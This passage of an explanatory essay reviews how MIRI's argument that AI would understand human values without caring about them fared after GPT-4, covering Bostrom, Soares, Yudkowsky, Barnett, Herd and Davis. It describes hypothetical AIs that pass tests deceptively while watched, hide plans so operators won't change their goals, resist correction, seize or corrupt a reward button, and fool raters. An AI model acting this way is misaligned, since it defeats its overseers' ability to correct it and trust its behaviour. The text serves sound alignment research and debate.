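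He was willing to believe that "before the end of the world" a computer might notice someone changing "Fred" to "George" throughout a program and offer to finish the job. He thought it would be much harder for a computer that had never heard of video games to watch a person play *Super Mario Bros.* and work out that the player wanted to survive. He generally expected that "commercial-grade AIs stay well below human levels of abstraction", and that their concepts would later become suddenly more sophisticated. He said that if he had seen a gradual commercial path to machines that could work out what humanity would want on reflection, he would have left that problem to industry.

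This counts against the early-understanding claim more clearly than the 2010 remark does. Of the participants, Amodei came closest to making that claim. According to Steinhardt's summary, Amodei found it quite plausible that people would build a question-answering system that understood English as well as humans do, while Yudkowsky thought such a system would need so much extra reasoning that it would end up with goals of its own. Yudkowsky said he wasn't sure he had followed all of this. He guessed that a goal-free system of this kind might be possible but would take 50 years longer to develop than a Friendly AI.

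### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He used the term "perverse instantiation" for cases where a superintelligence satisfies its final goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. In his examples, a machine told to make people smile paralyzes their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centers of their brains. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, compared such a machine to a genie that does what people asked for rather than what they wish they had asked for.

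Bostrom anticipated the reply that a superintelligence would surely know people hadn't meant this. He granted that it may well know, but argued that its goal is to make people happy in the sense written into its code, so it cares about what the programmers meant only as a means to that goal. In a few sentences, he stated the indifference claim and allowed for the comprehension claim. Many more people read his book than followed the exchange between Loosemore and Bensinger.

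In his chapter on acquiring values, he called the task of giving a machine a chosen value as its final goal the value-loading problem, and presented it as a dilemma about timing. While a machine is unintelligent, it may be unable to understand or even represent any value that means something to people. If its makers wait until it is superintelligent, it may resist their attempts to change its goals.

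The dilemma has an obvious gap between its two halves, since a machine might understand human values well enough to be useful while still being too weak to resist. Bostrom's wording allows for this, because he wrote only that an unintelligent machine *might* lack the ability. But the problem is hardest if there is no such period, or if it passes too quickly for anyone to use.

### MIRI's first research agenda

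MIRI published its first technical agenda on 23 December 2014 and announced it in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), describes a hypothetical superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer. It steals resources, kidnaps people to experiment on, and builds robotic laboratories that ruin the biosphere. Its operators meant it to cure cancer "without doing anything bad", but a machine needs a great deal of shared human knowledge to apply that phrase.

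They wrote that building a system clever enough to work out the intended goal is not enough, because its makers must also build it to pursue that goal. They supported this with the comparison to contraception. They also called it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions in machine-readable form, even for a simple task. They presented getting a system to pursue the goal and writing the goal down as separate difficulties, within two paragraphs of each other.

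Soares and Fallenstein left language off their list of research topics. They reasoned that people could leave computer vision and language processing to the machines, since almost any intelligent agent would want to improve its abilities in these areas. They assumed that understanding would come without special effort, which is one reason to doubt that MIRI saw teaching a machine to understand people as the main problem.

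A revised version of *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) added that a capable automated engineer could contribute to language processing even if its own linguistic abilities were "initially lacking". The sentence describes a possibility, not a forecast, but it suggests that Soares and Fallenstein found it natural to imagine an AI that was good at engineering before it was good at language. Developers in fact got fluent language first.

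The revision also renamed the section on values from "The Value Learning Problem" to "Value Specification". Taylor et al. (2016) kept the new term in a later MIRI agenda on machine learning, using it for research on making intended goals easier to state. They contrasted it with "error tolerance", research on systems that avoid serious side effects even when the stated goal is imperfect.

### Soares on learning values from examples

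Soares explored the difficulty in much more detail in January 2015. He agreed that nobody could write down values by hand, but he compared the task to recognizing cats in a video. Programmers can't write a rule that defines a cat, but they can train a system to recognize cats, and he thought they might similarly train one to recognize good outcomes. He therefore saw the impossibility of writing down values by hand as a reason to use learning, and then asked what could go wrong with learning.

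One danger is that the examples leave something out. Soares returned to Hibbard's plan for a machine that maximizes signs of human happiness, and noted that Hibbard had acknowledged the flaw in 2012. Nearly every happy-looking thing people have seen was about two meters tall and had moral worth, so the examples don't show that size and worth matter. A machine that maximizes the number of happy-looking things will make them as small and easy to make as it can. With a fixed amount of matter *M*, it can build *M*/*m* objects of mass *m*, so if it replaces 70-kilogram people with 7-gram smiling figures, it gets 10,000 times as many.

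Soares quoted the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said that a system optimizing a goal that depends on only some of the variables in a situation will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those other variables, they may hate the result. Adding a rule against each bad outcome they can think of would still leave the system free to produce bad outcomes they hadn't thought of.

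A learner can also find the wrong pattern in its examples. Soares retold an old story about a program trained to spot tanks hidden among trees. It did very well on pictures held back for testing, but failed on new ones. The pictures without tanks were taken on a sunny day and those with tanks on a cloudy one, and the program had learned to measure brightness.

Even a correct goal may stop working when the machine's beliefs improve. In another example, programmers define diamond as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and build a tool that finds atoms in the machine's model of the world. The machine then discovers protons, neutrons and electrons, and its new model contains no basic objects called atoms. It now knows more about diamonds than before, but its goal no longer refers to anything in that model.

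Soares wanted the machine to ask its operators about anything the examples left unclear. He feared that it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and that the programmers would lose interest before it asked whether happy people need brains. Any adult could tell it which question matters most, but Soares wrote that this "may not be obvious to the system".

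He did see a possible solution. A system with a good enough model of people might already contain the answers, and the difficulty would be getting it to use them "in exactly the right way". The paper comes no closer than this to the early-understanding claim. But he considered this method important in the long run and hard to make progress on immediately, so he was evidently not counting on developers to produce suitable models of people in the next few years.

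He also warned that a system might pass every test if it knew that it was being observed and that its operators disapproved of its goals, because passing would be its only way to get out and pursue those goals. This machine understands its operators before they release it, but it uses that understanding against them, like the machine in Yudkowsky's 2013 comment.

In a short 2015 piece on value loading, Yudkowsky argued from Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" that an AI could understand human values without caring about them. He reasoned that an agent's goals contain information that its beliefs do not supply, so for any mind that prefers a flourishing civilization to paperclips, one can describe a slightly different mind with the opposite preference. He also observed that nobody could yet test a solution, because existing programs weren't clever enough to show most of the expected problems.

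### Smiles in 2016 and a broom in 2017

Yudkowsky retold the story of the smile-maximizing AI in a 2016 talk, with more stages. After an upgrade, the machine asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and the programmers add a penalty for giving anyone drugs. A smarter version realizes that it could alter people's brains to produce their own opiates, which the penalty doesn't cover.

By this time the machine can crudely model its programmers' psychology. It predicts that they would change its utility function if they knew its plans, so it behaves reassuringly. The programmers are excited because it seems to be getting many new moral problems right.

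This text comes closest of all these to describing early understanding. The machine talks with its makers in plain English and gives them good moral answers while they can still switch it off. But Yudkowsky was illustrating how a penalty fails, not predicting the order in which real systems would acquire their abilities. The good answers are also part of a deception, so they would give the programmers false confidence.

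The story also illustrates the specification claim. Each time the programmers forbid one way of producing smiles, the machine finds the nearest one they haven't forbidden. Understanding English better would not help, since the machine already knows what the programmers would prefer.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google that drew on Yudkowsky's, used an example from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the workshop. In a passage that Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. He explained that the goal Mickey gave the broom left out many other things Mickey cares about.

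The broom keeps pouring because more water can still raise its expected score. If it gets 1 point when the cauldron is full and 0 when it isn't, its expected score is the probability that the cauldron is full. That probability never quite reaches 1, because there might be a leak or the broom might have misjudged the water level. Another bucket might raise it from 0.999 to 0.9999, and the goal deducts no points for a wet floor.

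Mickey's broom is a worse example than the smile machine, because audiences will naturally assume the broom is too stupid to know what Mickey wants. Soares himself blamed its goal. He thought that most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values and in correctly connecting what it learned to the part of the machine that chooses actions. He thus identified both the specification problem and the loading problem, and treated them as unsolved.

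A 2017 article on Arbital, a reference site that carried many of MIRI's ideas, divided the specification problem more carefully. According to the article, people would ideally have a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value. A rule that could learn this function from evidence might be much simpler than the function itself, but nobody had yet proposed a formal version of such a rule that survived criticism. By then the specification claim covered at least two difficulties, writing values down and stating how a machine should learn them.

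### The missing forecast

None of these texts predicts that developers would soon have fluent, fairly harmless machines that could answer moral questions about as well as an ordinary person. Bensinger acknowledged this in a comment that Barnett quotes, writing that he and Yudkowsky "didn't predict" that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for example before it could match people in general scientific ability. Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only just before they reached human-level general intelligence, too late for anyone to use that understanding to help make them safe.

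The 2010 remark, the 2013 conversation and Bostrom's dilemma all fit this guess. But the pessimists never argued at length that early understanding was impossible, and in most of these texts they didn't raise the question. The table has a dash where a text has little or nothing on the claim, to distinguish the pessimists' silence from their doubts.

| Text | A superintelligence will understand | Understanding won't bring caring | Weak AI will already understand | Values are hard to specify |
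|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007: Yudkowsky on the Outcome Pump | – | Hinted | – | Stated |
| 2010: Yudkowsky's approval of the line about English | – | – | Leans against | – |
| 2011: Yudkowsky's paper on complex values | – | Implied | – | Stated |
| 2013: Yudkowsky's comment under Bensinger's essay | Implied | Stated | Only in a deceptive machine | – |
| 2013: Yudkowsky in the Open Philanthropy transcript | Stated, with a qualification | Stated | Leans against | Stated |
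| 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* | Granted | Stated | Leans against | Stated |
| 2014: Soares and Fallenstein | Implied | Stated | Leans slightly against | Stated |
| 2015: Soares on value learning | Implied | Stated | Only in a deceptive machine | Stated |
| 2016: Yudkowsky's talk on smiles | Implied | Stated | Only in a deceptive machine | Stated |
| 2017: Soares on the broom | – | Implied | – | Stated |

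## Did GPT-4's grasp of ethics refute anything the pessimists had said?

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, or neural network trained to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. GPT-4 gave sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant when they asked it to do something. It was also far too weak to take over the world. The pessimists had never forecast a machine like this, so people began to ask whether it counted against them.

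Critics cited Yudkowsky's 2007 essay, in which the Outcome Pump gets a mother out of a burning building by hurling her from it, and said that GPT-4 plainly understood why that was wrong. MIRI's defenders replied that the genie in these arguments had always understood what people wanted, and that the hard part was making it care. In October 2023 Matthew Barnett tried to get past this exchange by working out exactly what MIRI had claimed. Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger all answered him in the comments.

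### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett accepted most of the usual defense of MIRI, agreeing that it had never expected AI to fail to understand human values and had always treated making AI care about them as a further problem. But he also remembered its researchers "making a big deal" about value specification, and he thought GPT-4 had made that problem look much easier.

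For Barnett, specifying values takes more than understanding them. An AI that merely understands people's values might lie when someone asks about them, or say nothing. A solution to value specification is something people can use. They describe an outcome, and it tells them how good the outcome is. In principle, they could then connect it to a machine that maximizes whatever function it receives. His argument has four steps:

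1. MIRI said that it would be hard to obtain an explicit function that matches ordinary human judgments of value.
2. GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones, at least in text, nearly as well as an average person.
3. It gives its verdicts openly, so people can read them and use them.
4. Value specification is therefore easier than MIRI suggested, and MIRI should also become somewhat more hopeful about alignment, the whole task of getting AI to pursue what people intend.

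Barnett expected models after GPT-4 that could handle images as well as text to supply a "human value function" about as good as a person, and he offered to bet against anyone who doubted this. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values or had completely solved the specification problem.

Bensinger told Barnett that MIRI had never considered such a function an important part of the alignment problem. Barnett replied by citing the 2017 Arbital article, which describes an ideal function for rating any state of the universe. According to the article, such a function "probably solves the whole problem", since a superintelligence would be good at working out the facts. This is Barnett's best evidence. The "whole problem" may mean only the problem of identifying values, and the article describes a perfect function, not the opinions of an average person. Even so, the passage is hard to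 reconcile with Bensinger's claim.

### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky wrote that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. The difficulty was getting human values into its preferences, and being able to predict those values doesn't put them there. He explained that nobody knows how to do this, and that the complexity of human values makes the task even more dangerous than if the AI needed only one simple preference.

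He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine, if anyone could build one, might well contain good bearings. But better bearings shouldn't make engineers more hopeful about perpetual motion, because friction was never the main obstacle.

The comparison explains his view well but assumes its most controversial part. Better bearings can't bring perpetual motion closer because physics rules it out, but no known law rules out connecting an AI's knowledge of values to its choices, and Yudkowsky himself thought this possible in principle. Early aircraft are a fairer comparison, because a light engine became very valuable once the Wright brothers had learned to steer, even though it was no use to anyone before then.

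Yudkowsky also admitted that "nobody actually predicted GPT-4". He said that the intermediate stages of a technology are harder to foresee than where it will end up, and that MIRI had therefore not worded its old explanations to prevent misunderstandings after GPT-4 appeared. This reasonably excuses the wording, but it is also an important concession, because people can use an AI's understanding only if it arrives in the intermediate stages, while they are still in control.

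Barnett complained that Yudkowsky's reply was aimed at someone else's argument. This was true of the opening, which rebuts the claim that MIRI expected superintelligences to misunderstand people, a claim Barnett had explicitly disowned. But the passage about ball bearings does address Barnett's argument, because Yudkowsky would count even a perfectly usable value function as part of an AI's ability to predict rather than part of what it cares about.

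Another participant wrote that everyone agreed about what a superintelligence would understand, but that Yudkowsky had apparently expected AI to grasp human concepts only just before it became superintelligent. In reply, Yudkowsky listed what he thought had changed. He considered the success of deep learning a huge reason for pessimism, because nobody can see what a large network is doing, and the success of language models a small reason for optimism, because engineers might find a way to make English sentences an essential part of a machine's thinking.

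He took little comfort from the moral answers, since no sane plan would put a model's predictions of human moral talk in charge of the galaxy. He would rather give a superintelligence traits such as corrigibility, a willingness to let people correct it. He thought the training text lacked these traits because humans don't have them. A commenter answered that people do write about them, so a model can learn the concepts. That is true and weakens his objection, but writing about corrigibility is different from giving examples of people who are corrigible.

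### How good does the judge have to be?

Soares replied that answering moral questions was never the hard part of specifying values. In his example, GPT-4 knows that a driver who gets a flat tire while taking a woman in labor to the hospital should call an ambulance. The hard part is to single out something that would still be good if a superintelligence pursued it as hard as it could. He thought this required a different kind of knowledge, not better moral judgment than GPT-4's, and that most of this knowledge doesn't appear in anybody's answers to dilemmas.

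A good judge can be a bad target for a search, as some invented figures show. Suppose a machine searches through a million plans, and the judge gives top marks to all ten excellent ones. The judge is wrong about only one plan in 10,000, but each mistake gives top marks to a terrible plan, so 100 terrible plans get them too. If the machine picks at random from the plans with top marks, it has a 100/110 chance, or about 91 percent, of picking a terrible one. If people had thought of 20 plans themselves and shown them to the same judge, the chance of even one such mistake would have been about 0.2 percent.

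Barnett answered that GPT-4 understood much subtler points than when to call an ambulance. He assumed that ordinary people can recognize what is worth pursuing, and claimed that GPT-4 could nearly match them. He asked Soares to name something people could do in this area that models would still be unable to do by, say, 2028.

Soares denied that ordinary people could specify human values, at least directly and in a form suitable for a superintelligence. He thought that sufficiently careful people could do so indirectly, by telling the machine to work out what humanity would want after much more thought. He didn't expect an upcoming model trained only on text from before 1991 to invent such an indirect method when asked what superintelligent machines should do.

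That is a strange test of moral judgment, since hardly any humans would pass it either, and Soares acknowledged that it was only loosely related to the ability. He had a better argument for preferring careful people to a model of them, which was that if a superintelligence pursued what a human, as modeled by GPT, would want on reflection, small flaws in the model could grow into large differences in the result.

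The older texts contain two standards, and GPT-4 came close to meeting only the easier one. Barnett pointed out that the 2007 essay requires "all the judgments you would make", which is an ordinary person's standard. Soares applied a harder standard, and the record supports his recollection that Yudkowsky had long thought the difficulty lay in cases people can't easily judge. In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that a machine would learn whatever makes people say yes, including all the ways of fooling them.

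Soares also estimated that choosing what to aim for was less than 20 percent of the alignment problem. Yudkowsky had already put it at about 10 percent in 2013. By MIRI's own estimates, even a complete solution to that part would have left most of the problem unsolved.

### Asking a model and phoning a person

Bensinger conceded that the early progress in language, which he and Yudkowsky hadn't foreseen, should change some of their expectations about AI, but he denied that it should make them much more hopeful about alignment. Greater hope would be justified only if they had once believed that alignment was hard largely because machines were bad at language, and he pointed out that MIRI had explicitly said in its 2014 agenda that this wasn't the problem.

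He then asked what Barnett's value function was for, and why asking a model what people value would help when an AI could already ask a person. Someone in the discussion said that a few lines of code could tell a machine to dial a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks this solves any part of alignment.

The best answer was that engineers can build a model's judgment into the system, but not the judgment of a person at the other end of a phone. A commenter explained that the person would know too little about the decision, couldn't take in all the relevant facts, and would be slower and less clever than the machine asking for advice. A language model inside the system could use the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happened.

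A built-in model could have a large advantage over a person in speed alone. If an AI makes 10,000 decisions a day, the model could check every one, while a person who needs a minute for each could check only 480 in an eight-hour day, or less than 5 percent.

Another commenter described a change in how people imagined building AI. In MIRI's older picture, engineers have to choose a machine's goal before it has learned what humans value. With language models, they start from components that already contain the relevant concepts, so they can refer to those concepts when specifying the goal.

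Bensinger's question therefore has a good answer, but the answer doesn't remove Soares's worry. A built-in judge reviews far more decisions than a human adviser, and it may still approve a plan that somebody has designed to fool it.

Bensinger also asked how, concretely, good language ability would help people handle a superintelligence that was, say, eight years away. One commenter suggested making AI systems reason in written text that people could read, and told him to spend five timed minutes thinking about the problem. Bensinger said that MIRI had already shown interest in this kind of research. He thought it might be slightly useful but wouldn't solve a major part of the problem.

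### Pausing while the machine is still weak

Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, proposed a fuller answer in *The (partial) fallacy of dumb superintelligence* (2023), published two weeks after Barnett's essay. He began with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had rejected a familiar story in a public debate that year. In the story, people ask an AI to fix climate change and it eliminates humans because they cause carbon emissions. Mitchell called this the fallacy of dumb superintelligence. Herd traced the phrase to Loosemore, who had made the same argument 11 years earlier with a different example.

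Herd thought Mitchell was half right. Knowing what people mean doesn't make an AI want to do it, but it gives developers something to use. They can stop training when the system understands human values fairly well and isn't yet dangerous, and then connect its goals to what it has learned. He described three ways to do this:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of a model's answers they prefer, and further training makes such answers more likely. A limited number of judgments has a wide effect because the model already has the relevant concepts.
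- Developers can build an agent around a language model and give it goals in plain English, including the goal of doing what particular people want.
- In a plan by the researcher Steven Byrnes, developers get a partly trained system to think about "human flourishing", and then adjust the part of it that scores plans so that it values whatever matches that thought.

According to Herd, earlier writers had ruled out this approach because they expected AI to improve suddenly and unpredictably. If a system might become smart enough to escape before anyone could stop the training, it would be madness to let it learn about people first. Deep networks improve fairly predictably, at least below the human level, so he thought developers could probably pause training in time.

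Herd's approach fills the gap in Bostrom's dilemma between a machine too simple to understand human values and one too powerful to correct. It also develops a commenter's 2013 suggestion to Bensinger, "Then solve semantics in a seed." Herd expected the result to be loose at first, and he left open whether it would last as the system kept learning or met new situations. Developers now routinely use human feedback and plain-English goals, which shows that the approach is practical, but not that it would still work on a superintelligence.

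### The note on the 2007 essay

In his May 2024 note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky complained that people were using the essay as proof that he had once expected superintelligences to misunderstand human values. He wrote that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and that the essay is about how much information human values contain, which matters to a larger argument about what people would have to get a superintelligence to want.

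Readers still had good reason to connect the pump with AI, since Yudkowsky had reused the burning-building example in 2011 to discuss an AI's utility function. One reviewer of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* called it implausible to deny that the story is a parable about AI.

Barnett wasn't sure whether the note was a response to him, but he replied in October 2024. He asked why the complexity of values would matter at all unless it made them harder to get into an AI. If people had a function that reliably rated every outcome, the AI would no longer need to care about something complicated. It would only need to care about the function's output, which its makers could pick out with a very short instruction.

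Yudkowsky thought that even a perfect function would not remove the main obstacle, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal. He also denied that engineers could simply plug the function in, since it would have to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the function is a person pressing a button, for example, a machine that investigates what controls the button will discover that it can drug the person or seize the button.

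The seriousness of this danger depends on what the machine tries to maximize. A machine that maximizes button presses has a reason to seize the button. But a machine that scores each plan with the function as it stands today would give seizing the button a low score, because the function rates that outcome as bad. It would not corrupt the function, for the same reason that Agent 1 would not rewrite its scoring rule. Engineers would still have to build such a machine, and Yudkowsky's complaint was that nobody knew how.

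Barnett was more hopeful about supervision. He argued that judging a piece of work is usually easier than producing it, and that people can monitor a powerful AI with the help of tools that have no goals of their own. Yudkowsky objected that such proposals came years after the 2007 essay and had no bearing on its point. As another reader observed, Barnett had never disputed that point, only the larger argument.

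### Two ways to argue from complexity

A commenter in the same thread then noticed that people were using the complexity of values in two different arguments. The missed-target argument is that an AI will get its goals from a process its makers don't know how to steer, and such a process is very unlikely to produce something as complicated as human values by accident. The pointing argument is that the more complicated a goal is, the more work people must do to state it or pick it out.

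The mathematics behind the missed-target argument is simple. Suppose it takes *N* bits to describe human values, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. There are 2ᴺ strings of that length, and only one is right, so a process that picks one at random succeeds with probability 1/2ᴺ.

Another commenter objected that complexity matters little to this argument, because a process that nobody controls would be very unlikely to produce even a simple goal the makers had chosen. If that goal took only 20 bits to specify, the chance of hitting it would already be less than one in a million, so the makers would miss it almost as surely as they would miss human values.

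Complexity matters much more if the makers have partial control. If they can fix *k* of the bits and leave the rest to chance, the probability of success is

P = 1/2ᴺ⁻ᵏ, or 1 if *k* is at least *N*.

The table compares three goals, using invented lengths. The instruction to ask the model is short because the model is already on the computer.

| What the makers can control | A simple goal (20 bits) | Human values written out in full (1,000 bits) | "Ask the model what is good, and do that" (30 bits) |
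|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 2²⁰, about a million | 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 2³⁰, about a billion |
| 30 bits | Certain | 1 in 2⁹⁷⁰ | Certain |

If the makers can control 30 bits, a short instruction takes them from almost certain failure to success, which greatly weakens the pointing argument. If they can't control anything, a short instruction only improves their chances from hopeless to one in a billion, and the missed-target argument still stands. The calculation also holds only if the model's answers are good enough to pursue, which Soares denied.

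The commenter who had separated the two arguments illustrated this with a story about growing meat in vats. Alice needs cells with about 500 particular genetic variants. Bob tells her that her target has become very simple, because a computer program can now score any genome for this purpose and she can just refer to it. Alice replies that her cells don't run the program. She now knows exactly which genome she wants but still has no way to put it into a cell.

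Herd answered that this was a fair description of 2007, but that people now had several plausible plans for using what an AI knows to direct what it does. The commenter said that this changed the subject. Both were right, since a short instruction helps only people who can install it, as the commenter said, and Herd was offering ways to install it.

At least one of the pessimists' texts, *Complexity of value*, makes the pointing argument. It predicts that building AI that does the right thing will be hard because niceness "requires a lot of work to specify". But the article defines its thesis only for an AI that must manage "without further looking at humans" once its makers have finished it, and it rules out only solutions that are simple and "non-meta". An instruction to consult a model of human judgment is a meta solution. Barnett's objection therefore counts against the prediction that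 specifying niceness takes a lot of work, but not against the thesis as the article defines it.

### Doomimir and Simplicia

*Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, by Zack Davis (2023), another LessWrong writer, turns the dispute into a play between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Simplicia begins by showing off a conversation in which GPT-4 agrees to let her shut it down. Doomimir says that this is only role-play. He asks her to imagine that people capture an intelligent alien and force it to act in a play. The alien can learn to speak an obedient character's lines perfectly. If the director wonders whether it is planning to rebel after the show, a stagehand can't answer him by pointing out that its character is obedient in the script.

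Simplicia replies that the alien actress had her own desires before anyone captured her, whereas a neural network starts out with none and is fitted to examples of human behavior. One reader thought even Simplicia conceded too much, since there was no evidence of any such actress inside GPT-4. Another thought the conversation about shutdown proved nothing, because typing a question about shutdown isn't the same as trying to shut a system down. A third suggested a better test: give the model a command that supposedly deletes it, tell it to shut itself down, and see whether it uses the command.

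Simplicia also has a good reply to the missed-target argument. She describes a small network that learned addition on a clock with 59 hours from 80 percent of the possible sums. Training left out about 696 of the 3,481 (59 × 59) sums, and each could have any of 59 answers, so there were 59⁶⁹⁶, or roughly 10¹²³², ways to fill the gaps. The network still learned to add correctly. Training isn't a random choice among everything that fits the examples, so counting the possibilities doesn't tell us how likely a result is. But addition is a very tidy rule, and the example doesn't show that training would favor human values in the same way.

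Doomimir's strongest point is that a superintelligence trained on ratings of its plans will eventually learn to fool the rater, whether that is a person or a language model such as GPT. Simplicia asks why anyone needs a machine that powerful when many cheap, clever language models that stay in character could do so much useful work. Doomimir thinks that people who relied on those models would already have given up control of the future.

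Her question shows that the two sides disagree about what a machine's moral judgment would be used for. GPT-4's was already valuable for advice and for work that people can check, but a machine that searches for the highest-scoring plan in the universe would need something much better. Davis didn't name a winner, and in the sequel, *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), Simplicia comes back because their first conversation had been "all over the place".

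### Barnett's second version

Herd made a similar complaint about the real debate. He called Barnett's essay extremely important but "not well executed", and thought Davis had done a much better job of refining the questions. Barnett agreed about the execution, writing in a comment a year later that he had been careless with his language and that using MIRI's own framing had been a mistake.

In a simpler restatement, he wrote that people on LessWrong around 2015 commonly imagined that developers would give a general AI one specific goal, and that it would pursue this goal to an extreme they never intended. Language models usually do what the user meant, so he thought the old worry was misguided as a description of them. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* goes further and argues that AI is "basically" already learning to follow people's intentions. It says current models seem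 nice and a little naive, like the world's smartest 12-year-old.

The restatement is better because it concerns what models do, not only what they can say. It also fits the history of the dispute, which nearly always involved a fixed goal. But good behavior in a weak machine doesn't show which side is right, because Yudkowsky's smile-maximizing AI also pleases everyone during development.

### Which claims lost support

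GPT-4 is stronger evidence against the pessimists' expectations about timing than against their other claims. It is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's 2013 view that commercial AI would stay well below human levels of abstraction, or with his guess that a goal-free system with a human grasp of English might take 50 years longer to build than a Friendly AI. The 2010 remark about understanding English, which he had approved, has held up better. As one commenter noted, it allowed for a gap of up to a few decades, and that much time hasn't passed yet.

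Soares's fears about learning values from examples have also lost some force. The machine he imagined in 2015 might have taken weeks to ask whether happy people need brains, whereas GPT-4 could already answer that they do. The claim that values are hard to specify is therefore much weaker for everyday purposes than it was. It remains plausible for a goal that a superintelligence would pursue without limit, because nobody has tested GPT-4's judgments, or anyone else's, under those conditions.

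GPT-4's moral answers hardly bear on the claim that understanding human values doesn't make an AI care about them. Suppose that a model that cares about human values would answer a set of moral questions well 95 percent of the time, and that an indifferent model with the same knowledge would do so just as often. Good answers then wouldn't change the odds that a model cares.

Barnett was therefore right that MIRI had something to reconsider, though his value function is probably not the most important part of it. The pessimists had planned for a world in which nobody could discuss human values with a machine until it was almost too late. Instead, developers had years to question such machines, train them and correct their mistakes while it was still safe.

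## Does the argument hold when goals are trained and not written?

In his 2013 essay, Bensinger assumed that programmers would write a machine's goal as code. GPT-4's goal, if it has one, came from training, and whatever guides the model's choices lies somewhere in a vast collection of numbers that nobody can read. In an interview with Soares, the political scientist Yascha Mounk said that a traditional program may take its instructions too literally, but its programmers can fix that, whereas the way companies now build AI makes it much harder for them even to understand what it is doing. The pessimists therefore needed a new reason to expect a bad goal.

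### How a language model gets its behavior

Developers begin with pretraining. The model reads a passage of human text, assigns a probability to every possible next word, and receives a penalty that depends on how unlikely it thought the real next word was. Over a whole text, the penalty is

L = −Σ log P(*w*ₜ | *w*₁, …, *w*ₜ₋₁),

where *w*ₜ is the word at position *t*. With logarithms to base 2, a word to which the model gave a probability of one half costs 1 point, and a word to which it gave one in 1,024 costs 10. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure called gradient descent slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to lower the penalty. To predict how a quarrel, a confession or a court judgment will continue, the model has to learn a great deal about what people approve of.

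The next stage is post-training. People compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to give answers that this network scores highly. A model can also judge some answers by applying written principles. Anthropic sets out its principles for Claude, its family of language models, in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). According to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the company uses this document in both reinforcement learning and supervised learning, where a model learns from example answers. Developers also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.

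A language model learns what people mean by "honest" and "harmless" during pretraining, before its developers do much to shape its behavior. This reverses the order in Bensinger's account, in which programmers fixed the goal long before the machine understood people.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, explained why it matters whether a system has a concept before its motives are shaped. Natural selection couldn't have given our ancestors a desire for genetic fitness as such, because they had no concept of it, whereas AI developers can reward a model that already has the concept of honesty. Carlsmith cited Bensinger's phrase about the genie and agreed that a system can have a concept without being motivated by it. But he thought concepts that arrive so early are more likely to become part of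 a system's motives. This considerably weakens the pessimists' comparison with contraception.

But the reversal is only partial. A model that keeps learning after post-training may gain abilities and ideas it didn't have when people were judging its answers, and what it learned from those judgments may not cover how to use them.

### Does reality bite back?

In 2013 Bensinger said that reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad goals, and in 2023 he applied the idea to trained systems in the comments on Barnett's essay. A system that reasons badly about psychology will probably reason badly about economics and astrophysics too, so training on almost any difficult subject will expose the defect. But a system that doesn't care about human welfare may predict the orbits of planets as well as one that does.

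A commenter replied that developers decide which errors training penalizes, so if half of the training examples and half of the tests are about good conduct, the system is penalized as much for a wrong preference as for a false belief. Quintin Pope, another critic of the pessimists, had given similar advice in *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*: "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions".

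Bensinger answered with the example of a developer who wants a very capable AI to fill the universe with diamond. He agreed that training can push the AI somewhat in this direction, but gave three reasons why the pressure is weaker than the pressure toward true beliefs:

- The AI might acquire an unrelated goal, such as calculating digits of pi, and also come to believe that making diamonds is the best way to achieve it. It would then behave just like the AI the developer wanted, so training would not select against it.
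- Skills tend to improve together. Whatever makes the AI better at one Atari game will probably help it with others, but won't make it care more about diamonds.
- If the AI learns only part of the goal, such as a liking for carbon atoms, nothing pushes it to learn the rest. An AI with half the skills it needs does have a reason to acquire the other half.

The commenter disputed the last reason. An AI that has learned not to lie, but hasn't learned that it may lie to Nazis hunting for someone, will lose points when that case comes up. As it masters the basic rules, its trainers can correct subtler mistakes, much as a robot learns to stumble forward before it learns to walk. The commenter also thought that not hurling coffee across the kitchen at someone who asked for a cup is part of the same lesson as not killing everyone when asked for a cure for cancer.

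The commenter was right that training can teach the finer points of conduct, and good traits may support one another more than Bensinger expected. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that rewarding such traits improved behavior well outside the areas they had trained on. But in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, other OpenAI researchers reported that the benefit of training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs didn't carry over to more realistic tests.

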